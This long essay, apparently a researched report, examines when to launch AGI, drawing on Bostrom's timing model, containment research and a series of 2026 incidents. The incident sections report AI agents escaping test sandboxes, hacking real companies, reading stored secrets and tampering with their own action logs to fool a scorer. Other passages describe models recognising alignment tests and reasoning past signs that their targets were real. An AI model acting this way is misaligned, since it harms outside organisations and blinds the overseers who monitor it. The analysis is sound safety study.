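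Bostrom also lets the decision-maker bring AGI forward, which produces his most controversial result. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years and the risk today is 20%. The best plan is then to get AGI immediately, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years before launching it at a risk of about 10.5%. Letting AGI arrive on schedule and then pausing for 9.4 months would lower the risk to about 9.4%, but the launch would come four and a half years later. For people now alive, reducing the risk by one percentage point isn't worth that delay. If the starting risk is 80% and the timeline is the same, there is no reason to bring AGI forward.

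His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The two halves rest on different assumptions. Someone can accept that developers should pause once a system is finished without accepting that they should rush to build it, especially if that person doubts the pause will happen.

### Deciding by tests instead of by date

A developer will not know exactly how risky its system is. Bostrom's last version starts with seven possible levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, and treats them as equally likely. The developer runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight, so one test barely helps to distinguish them, but a very risky system will usually fail repeatedly.

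After each result, the developer updates its estimate using Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. If AGI already exists, the first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average estimate has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass would lower it to about 24%, and a failure would raise it to about 64%.

The developer therefore follows a policy rather than a fixed date, launching when its risk estimate is low enough for that stage of the research and otherwise continuing to work. Bostrom computes the best policy by working backwards from the end in steps of about two and a half weeks.

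With AGI available now and the slower third stage, a system whose true risk is 1% waits 1.4 years on average, and one whose true risk is 99% waits 8.9 years. The safer system could have launched at once if its developer had known the risk, so the 1.4-year delay results from the developer's uncertainty.

Tests can lengthen or shorten the wait. In the same scenario, they extend the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. With a faster third stage, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because a run of good results lets the developer launch early. The overall benefit is small, at most 3.6% in Bostrom's measure of value, partly, he says, because he assumed that tests are rare and rather insensitive.

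The model's assumption that a system's chance of passing the tests depends only on how dangerous it is needs the most attention. The British replays of the Mythos 5 incident suggest that it can also depend on whether the system recognises the test. If dangerous systems pass because they recognise the test, a pass is much weaker evidence of safety than the model's use of Bayes' rule implies, and a developer following Bostrom's policy would launch too soon. Bostrom also requires that the people in charge be willing to let the results change their decision.

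### How much risk is left at launch

A system is often still unsafe at its optimal launch date. With all three refinements and a risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's optimal date leaves a risk of about 21%, whether the risk started at 50% or 99%. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, the best policy is to wait nearly 32 years and then accept a 58% chance that everyone dies.

The four-stage version is not much more comforting. If AGI exists now and the risk is 50%, the recommended pause is 1.3 years, which leaves a risk of about 26%. If the risk starts at 80%, the recommended pause is 6.3 years, which leaves a risk of about 32%.

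In the model, a developer who learns nothing from containment can also have a reason to stop waiting and launch, although failed research would normally be a reason for more caution. In the basic version, with no safety progress, the best policy is to launch immediately at a 95% risk, because that is still below the 97% limit. The refinements weaken this result considerably, and with all three in place the best policy at an 80% risk is never to launch.

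The right length for the pause therefore depends on whether the risk falls during it, and how fast. Bostrom's 70% and 25% are guesses. The evidence so far supports his view that access to the actual system helps, since OpenAI's staff found faults in their long-running model that earlier tests had missed. But finding faults doesn't show how much of the danger has been removed, and nobody knows how to measure that.

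The death rate during a pause is also uncertain. It would rise if near-AGI systems led to new weapons or a major war. Doubling it shortens the best pause, for example from 1.3 years to 6.6 months if AGI exists now and the risk is 20%. A medical breakthrough would lower the death rate and lengthen the best pause. With a 50% risk, cutting deaths to the level expected after a successful launch extends the pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 if people also discount the future at only 1.5% a year. Bostrom says that even a firm expectation of such a breakthrough could justify delaying launch by as much as 50 years.

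One commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely that longevity breakthrough is, although it would change his conclusions more than almost anything else. Others asked about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom replied that progress on either would be a good way to lengthen the optimal wait before release. But he said that longevity research has been slow and that very few people sign up for cryonics, even though he thinks present methods may already preserve people well enough to be revived.

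His analysis of the pause also leaves out the possibility that the system escapes or someone steals it. Either would amount to an early launch, at whatever level of risk the system had reached. A long pause is therefore less valuable than the tables suggest.

### Whose lives count

Most of the criticism has been about ethics. In the model, human extinction is as bad as the early deaths of everyone alive, because the loss of later generations counts for nothing. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called indifference to that loss "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions. He argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on faint hopes of immortality.

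Bostrom answered that he does not hold this view all things considered. He thinks it may deserve a voice in a "moral parliament", his term for weighing several ethical theories against one another, and that it helps to work out each theory's implications separately. In earlier papers, he did the same for the opposite view and showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. He also argued that governments act more as if they were looking after existing citizens than all possible future people. Another commenter supported him with a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

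A small change to the formula shows how much the wait depends on the aim. Suppose the aim is for humanity to survive, so that the danger of waiting is extinction from some other cause, and suppose for illustration that the chance of this is 0.1% a year. In the worked example, with a starting risk of 20%, the wait at the middle rate of progress grows from 2.9 years to about 9. At the slow rate it grows from zero to about 46 years.

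People don't have to go that far to change the answer. One commenter reran the basic model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the wait went from 8 months to 11 years, and their life expectancy was still about 1,000 years. The wait grew by at least four years in every case in Bostrom's basic table. The method is crude, as the commenter said, because it fixes the sacrifice instead of working out how much the future is worth. But it suggests that the short delays depend on people caring almost nothing about future generations.

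The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, credits Bostrom with much of his thinking about AI but finds the accelerationism in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. He objects that the paper measures people's wellbeing and largely ignores their preferences. He thinks the average person would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and would think the question mad. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he believes nobody should take such a step without the informed agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

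Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point about the surgery comparison, in which a planner seems to decide for the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient still makes the final decision, which an analysis of the odds can inform. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not address Häggström's point about preferences, because a patient who cares about the survival of the human race needs a different calculation.

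Bostrom discusses people's concern for others, but only for others who are alive now. Grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want a quick launch for their grandparents' sake. He thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

Häggström and Kulveit both accuse Bostrom's paper of a "motte-and-bailey", which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The modest claim is that certain assumptions lead to certain dates, and Bostrom does write that no policy follows from his analysis. But he also writes, without qualification, that surgery is "the appropriate analogy". Kulveit expected people to quote the metaphors and forget the assumptions. In February 2026, the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract in a post titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. The abstract includes the surgery and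 harbour metaphors, though it also mentions the person-affecting stance. Häggström says the thought of policymakers getting hold of the paper gives him nightmares.

Another commenter disputed the assumption that a launch ends either in long life for everyone or in death. If a few powerful people controlled the system, everyone else might live in permanent servitude, which could be worse than dying. Others doubted that everyone would get the new medicine. If only the rich lived to 1,400, the average gain would be tiny and would justify only a tiny risk.

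### Who could hold the date, and how a pause can backfire

The formulas assume that somebody can simply choose when to launch. Bostrom accepts that nobody can, and considers three ways a pause might come about.

He likes the first best. A developer that is ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. The drawback is that the delay is short. Bostrom put the leading company's advantage at a few months, which might cover the 3.6 months of his first stage but probably not the full 1.3 years.

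A government moratorium could last longer, perhaps too long. An international ban could close the gaps that a national one leaves, but if it worked, research could not continue anywhere, and a temporary halt might become permanent.

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. In several of them, AI work might move underground, or to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security would push the work into the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and a greater danger of an AI-assisted coup. Countries that signed a treaty might cheat, or fight over accusations of cheating. Even calling for a pause could draw attention to the technology's strategic value and intensify the race.

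Other items on the list are political. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If governments ignore the warnings and nothing terrible happens, the people who gave the warnings lose credibility. Badly designed rules could add paperwork without improving safety. Some campaigners might turn to violence, and AI companies might unite to defend themselves and sideline their own safety researchers.

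The remaining dangers come from the pause itself. It could cause a recession and make people more hostile to one another. It would leave the world exposed for longer to existing AI and to other threats that better AI might reduce. Enforcing it could require a control apparatus with totalitarian tendencies. The pause might never end, or chips and algorithms might keep improving during it, so that AI leaps forward once it is lifted.

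One commenter dismissed most of this list as straw men, arguing that several items describe a pause that fails, which is a reason to design it well, and that the world has controlled nuclear materials for decades without becoming totalitarian. Bostrom himself allows that an unsuccessful campaign could still do some good, such as by bringing more money into safety research.

Most of the list applies to broad moratoriums and the campaigns for them. A company that isolates one finished system for a few months creates no enforcement apparatus and needs no treaty. But its rivals still carry on, and waiting longer for whatever good the system could do still has dangers.

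It could also keep postponing the launch. One commenter thought the model had this flaw, because if the answer today is to wait three years, it might be the same next year, and so on for ever. This does not happen in the basic version, because the developer launches once the risk falls to a fixed level, and each year of safety work brings the risk closer to that level. Real people may be less consistent. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

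When rivals are level, none has a lead it can use to delay release. For that case, Bostrom suggests a limited agreement, for example between the United States and China, to suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

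## Can a capable system be kept contained while it is studied?

A pause before release only helps if the system stays where its developers put it. They could isolate it completely fairly easily by running it on a computer with no network connection, in a locked room, and letting nobody read its output, but then nobody would learn anything from it. The philosopher David Chalmers made this point in 2010 about an AI in a sealed simulation, which he thought would be pointless if no information came out.

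To study a capable system, developers read its answers, run the programs it writes and give it tools. They learn something from each of these, but each also gives the system a way to affect the world. An answer on a screen can affect the world only through what its reader does, while code has effects as soon as somebody runs it.

One response is to limit how the system communicates. The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested in 2019 that if superintelligence were known to be a decade away, developers should build an "oracle", which answers questions in a restricted form and has no internet access. An oracle would be safer than an agent that acts for itself, but researchers would learn little from it about how such an agent behaves over hours of work with real tools. It would also be less useful. Bostrom's case for a pause depends partly on researchers using the system's own abilities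 to speed up their safety work, which they can't do if the system is sealed off.

### Why testing may itself be unsafe

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) argue in *The AGI Containment Problem* that safety tests can themselves be dangerous when the system is at or above human intelligence, although engineers usually assume that such tests are safe. With some natural designs, the system would have an incentive to tamper with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet, or persuade its operators to do something dangerous.

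Having a task is enough to give the system these aims and an incentive to interfere, even if nobody builds them in. Almost any task goes better with more computing power, and the system is less likely to finish its task if the developers dislike the test results and change the system.

Babcock and colleagues ask for containers that hold even when developers don't know the system's goals or how capable it is. This is a demanding standard, because security engineers normally start by asking who the attacker is and what the attacker can do.

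### How capable a system isolation can hold

Few people doubt that developers can contain a system that can barely write working programs, and few expect any container to hold a vastly superhuman system forever. People disagree about how much useful ability lies between those two levels.

The case for a wide range rests on the defenders' advantages. They choose the hardware and can unplug the network. They can restart the system from a saved copy after each experiment, so it remembers nothing, and repeat a test a thousand times. They can prove mathematically that some of the container's software is free of certain kinds of flaw. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling untrusted AI, argued in 2024 that developers could probably get a lot of useful work even from systems that were trying to subvert them, as long as those systems were not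 far beyond human ability. The range might also grow. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so the defences would improve along with the systems they contain.

Yudkowsky thinks the range is narrow, largely because containment depends on the people guarding the system. In 2002 he began playing a boxed AI in text conversations with volunteers who were sure they would not let it out. The first two let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes and won one. He has never published the conversations, and five games are not much evidence, but he had only human intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, had already argued in 1993 that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers could eventually come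 up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worries that nobody would know when a system had become too capable to contain. A system whose aims conflict with those of the people containing it does best to cooperate while it is weak and act only when they can no longer stop it. Until then, it looks the same as a safe system. Bostrom therefore recommends containment only as a supplement to giving a system the right goals. The British replays of the Mythos 5 incident make his worry harder to dismiss, because models that suspected they were in an alignment test generally did not attack.

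### What the impossibility proof covers

In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. This result is narrower than the title of their paper, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, suggests.

The proof builds on a result by Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it eventually stops or runs for ever. Suppose there were a perfect harm checker, which always gave the right answer in a finite time. For any program T, one could write a new program that first runs T in a harmless simulation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program would be harmful if and only if T stops, so the checker's verdict on it would reveal whether T stops. Since no procedure can do that for every T, the perfect harm checker cannot exist.

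It may still be possible to contain a particular system. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but many individual programs are easy to judge, such as one that prints the number seven and stops. Developers can also let a checker answer "don't know" and refuse to run any program it doesn't clear. Virus scanners are useful even though Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can detect every computer virus.

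Containment also doesn't depend on predicting what a program will do. An unplugged cable blocks a harmful message whether or not anyone predicted it. The proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, although checking every state of a real machine would take far too long.

The proof rules out a universal test that would certify any AI system before release. A checker can avoid this limit by rejecting every system it cannot prove safe, but at present it would reject every frontier model, because nobody knows how to prove much about the behaviour of a model with billions of weights.

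### OpenAI's failure in July

Whether isolation works in practice depends heavily on the organisation running it. In 2026, isolation failed at several leading companies with systems that were not superhuman in every area.

| Incident | What developers were testing | Why isolation failed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hacking ability | The models' own action | 21 July, 13 days after the main attack began |
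| Anthropic, from April | Hacking ability | Configuration error | 30 July, about three months after the earliest case |
| Meta | Hacking ability | Configuration error | Early August |
| OpenAI, September | Searching for information | A model exploited a gap in network controls | 25 September, five days later |

OpenAI's July incident, in which its models broke into Hugging Face, is the clearest case of systems escaping containment. OpenAI (2026) said in a statement on 21 July that the test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they obtained it themselves. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, is now an ordinary commercial product.

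OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, in late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and announced the breach on 16 July without naming a culprit. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert came two days later, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. It told the public the next day.

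OpenAI disclosed the breach quickly but took 12 days from the start of the main attack, and about eight weeks from the first warning, to detect it. The victim noticed it before OpenAI did. Axios reports that in the meantime the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the tool that monitors the company's security.

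This matters for any plan to study a system in isolation, because researchers would rely on monitoring to learn when the isolation had failed. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert 11 days before the main attack, but the staff on call misjudged it. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

### Configuration errors at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model reached the internet and broke into the systems of one of three real organisations.

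In the tests, run with an outside firm, Irregular, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic and Irregular both thought the machines had no internet connection, but because of a misunderstanding between them, the connection was live. The models therefore did not have to defeat any barrier to reach the internet.

The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day, and published them on 30 July. The two victims it had reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly, and that watching the tests as they ran would have exposed the problem sooner.

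The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that they were real in all four runs and continued each time. Mythos 5 suspected it early but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it realised the targets were real. Anthropic warns against reading much into these differences because the runs were not designed to compare the models.

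In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It had seen both again in the British test. The later account is more convincing, because a configuration error explains how the models reached real companies but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that it had reached one.

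Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It admitted relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added software that blocks a model's attempts to probe or leave that environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

Meta had the same problem with the same contractor, Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that the model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta said it was investigating. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular said the cause was the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had disclosed, and denied that the model had escaped from a sandbox. A testing firm's mistakes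 can evidently affect more than one of the developers that use it.

There may be more cases that have not been made public. Willison (2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, writes that Google knew in July of three intrusions by its own model and said nothing publicly until the newspaper asked. Google explained that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as a real company.

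### Why the models broke in

None of this looks like an attempt to escape. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It also reports that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the July incident, found score-seeking but no sign of a longer-term plan. Anthropic says none of its models tried to copy itself elsewhere or deliberately escape.

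The July agents behaved worst on tasks that may have been impossible. Forlini reports that they coordinated on an improvised message board, and that 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from the hardest 22% of the test. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended means, which would have encouraged them to look for such means again.

To test this explanation, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 reinforcement learning environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. The researchers then put the model into simulated versions of the year's incidents, with another AI generating the results of its actions. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. Training that rewards cheating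 can therefore lead to break-outs even when nobody trains a system to escape. Anthropic doesn't think such training was the only cause of the real incidents.

This is only partly reassuring. A system pursuing a test score will presumably stop once it has the score, while one that wanted to be free would keep resisting its developers. But Babcock and colleagues predicted that even systems that didn't value freedom for itself would interfere with their tests as a means to some other end. The July agents did so, even tampering with the logs of their own actions to fool the automatic scorer.

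### OpenAI's two training pauses

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which Fortune (2026) described as the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

OpenAI used the time to separate risky work more strictly from the internet and to widen its monitoring, which had previously focused on employees' use of the models and on the largest training runs, and did not cover every other run in which a model used tools. Staff who receive the most serious kind of alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Steven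 Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing".

Isolation failed again on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent meant to have no internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. The incident was minor compared with the July attack, but it happened after the improvements, and OpenAI said it had exposed a gap in the company's network restrictions. (A later Reuters story dates it to 2 September, but Kahn's account, published that same week, puts it on the previous weekend.) Kahn also reports that the research firm Transluce had found signs of an OpenAI agent trying to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

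OpenAI stopped all use of its most capable models while it closed the gap. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

By then, OpenAI had also acknowledged dozens of earlier incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The Hugging Face attack now seems to have been the worst of many failures.

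### Whether stronger isolation would hold

A better-run project might have avoided most of these failures. Anthropic could have prevented its incidents just by checking that the machines were offline, and OpenAI could have stopped its test after the June alert. No company had put the models in a facility built to hold a dangerous system, with no outside connection. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that isolation must fail even when a developer spends heavily on it and accepts the delay.

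These incidents are stronger evidence about how hard it is to avoid mistakes at scale. Six of Anthropic's runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500. That rate would be excellent in many fields, but the six runs still led to break-ins at three organisations. Studying a system thoroughly means running it very many times, so even at a tiny failure rate, failures accumulate over a pause of a year or more.

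Security work can also miss important weaknesses. Anthropic had made security a company-wide priority in April, redirecting about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It says this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. OpenAI's September failure came after a summer of improvements, and in October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

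Developers can look for such weaknesses by attacking their own containers. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to have each model try to break out before an evaluation begins, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is sensible, but it has the problem Babcock and colleagues described, since the only realistic way to test the container is to run the system that might defeat it. A model of the kind Bostrom worries about could also deliberately fail to break out.

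OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. For now it has barred internet access during frontier-model training. This makes training safer, but it also means OpenAI may not see how a new model behaves with internet access until its employees start using it.

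## What have developers done with systems they judged too risky to release?

Companies have held back working language models several times since 2019. None was an AGI by its maker's account, but the cases show how developers behave when they think a system is dangerous and customers want it.

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several fairly convincing paragraphs. It published a small version and withheld the full one, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

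Meanwhile, OpenAI gave a few research groups access to the full model. One group found that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the model's output. When the company published the model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, withholding the model offered very little protection, because two recent graduates of Brown University had built and published their own version in August.

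GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. The company spent those seven months testing and adjusting it, with help from more than 50 outside experts. One group, the Alignment Research Center, checked whether an early version could copy itself and gather resources, and found it ineffective at this. OpenAI reported that the finished model was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content. OpenAI went ahead with the release even though forecasters had told it that waiting another six months would help to avoid speeding up the AI race.

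Some members of the public used GPT-4 without knowing it before OpenAI's seven months of caution were over. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, put a chatbot into its Bing search engine in early February and revealed five weeks later that it ran on GPT-4. By then the chatbot had threatened some users and told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's internal systems. The review went well, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

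On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because the model had been found to discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* reports that Anthropic's previous best model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Engineers with no security training could ask it for an attack in the evening and have one by morning.

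Anthropic instead gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with $100 million in usage credits. Under this programme, Project Glasswing, they could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic withheld general release so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had a tool as good. One flaw the model found had been in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, for 27 years.

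Doubts about the model's alignment played little part in the decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the announcement, describes Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model the company had trained. It rates the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models. Anthropic warned that its methods could easily prove inadequate for much more advanced systems, but it did not give this as a reason for withholding the current one. The company also said that its scaling policy, which ties safety measures to capability thresholds, did not require it to withhold the model.

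The hold ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards around it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Fable 5 automatically passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. (Three days later, a government order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks.)

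Mythos still had the dangerous ability in June. In a recent test, it had needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows. Anthropic went ahead with the release because it had become better at stopping customers from using that ability. But filters on customers' requests do not correct a model's own tendency to attack, and in July Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project during the British test. A hold spent mainly on preventing misuse was not well suited to finding that fault, and nobody knows whether a longer hold would have exposed it.

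### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

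This is the clearest case of a company withholding a finished model because of how the model itself behaved. OpenAI had just stopped all use of its most capable models after an agent got around its network restrictions.

OpenAI released a later flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after the news of the shelving. The tests had stopped a release, but it is unclear what a pass on the next attempt would prove, because models can recognise such tests.

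### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced several measures at once, and some of the coverage conflated them. The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic has not begun to pretrain, so there is no finished system to hold back, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, treats it as a pause in a release.

Amodei said Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier Claude model beyond January if the company was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders, from building models to work such as alignment, security and monitoring. Smaller-scale research continues, which Amodei says in a footnote will let the company make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier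 Claude model pretraining to January*).

Two other measures did involve finished systems. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because the filters that detect misuse were not yet good enough for them. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. Models already on sale stayed available, including Fable 5.2, released on 9 November.

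The last measure is the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model in capabilities research. Amodei calls this a first small step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors with less and less human involvement. He wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to about 50 km/h. After seeing the 14-day figure, Häggström revised the proposed speed to 85 km/h (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

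### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland took this figure from the project's model of AI takeoff, which simulates how progress speeds up as AI systems do more of the research. The calculation assumes that Anthropic delays one pretraining run but continues its research and development, so researchers can spend the six weeks looking for better methods to use in the next AI model. Lifland thinks the takeoff model slightly underestimates the delay.

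The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same simulation if developers keep to it throughout the takeoff. It delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Unlike a training delay, which happens once, the wait applies to each new model, and it slows the process by which better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

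A waiting period would slow progress toward superintelligence but not stop it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. The delays are this short because researchers would keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had argued in his first essay on the subject that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain that much time.

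All these numbers come from one model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also calls the estimates for the waiting periods highly uncertain. The numbers measure only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, not what a hundred extra people might achieve on alignment and security in the meantime. Six weeks of better preparation could be worthwhile even if the dangerous model arrives almost on schedule. But a delay of two or three days would give people outside Anthropic little time to prepare.

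### Publicity and commercial timing

Announcing that a product is too dangerous to sell also advertises it, as commenters on Reddit said about Mythos Preview. Some recalled that OpenAI had made a similar announcement about GPT-2. InfoQ quotes another commenter who suspected that Mythos Preview was simply very expensive to run and not especially good at anything except finding security flaws.

The evidence since then mostly goes against that second theory. Anthropic sold Fable 5 two months later at double the price of its Opus models, so the technology was expensive but evidently marketable. The comparison with GPT-2 is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI withheld GPT-2 over harms it imagined, while Anthropic had watched Mythos Preview break into real software before it decided. Publicity may still have been a second motive, since a company can welcome attention for a justified precaution.

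Anthropic made the November announcement only 11 days after raising $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record. By then its shares had dipped below their $83 offer price, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that they rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published the essay. If the announcement caused even part of that rise, the delay cost shareholders less than calling it a sacrifice suggests.

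One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend its time and computing power on their later training anyway, so the "delay" would be part of its normal cycle. Others replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee could expose it, and that moving many researchers off capabilities work is a real sacrifice. One of them added that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, which would have made it safer for Anthropic to slow down too.

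Amodei argues that six weeks is a lot to give up when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes circumstances decide for it.

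Outside checks would help settle such arguments. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR and other organisations access similar to an employee's, and they would be well placed to notice a sham delay. Adler, the former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint to Nolan about the summer's training pauses. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of companies' ad hoc decisions to slow down.

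### How the delays compare with the recommendations

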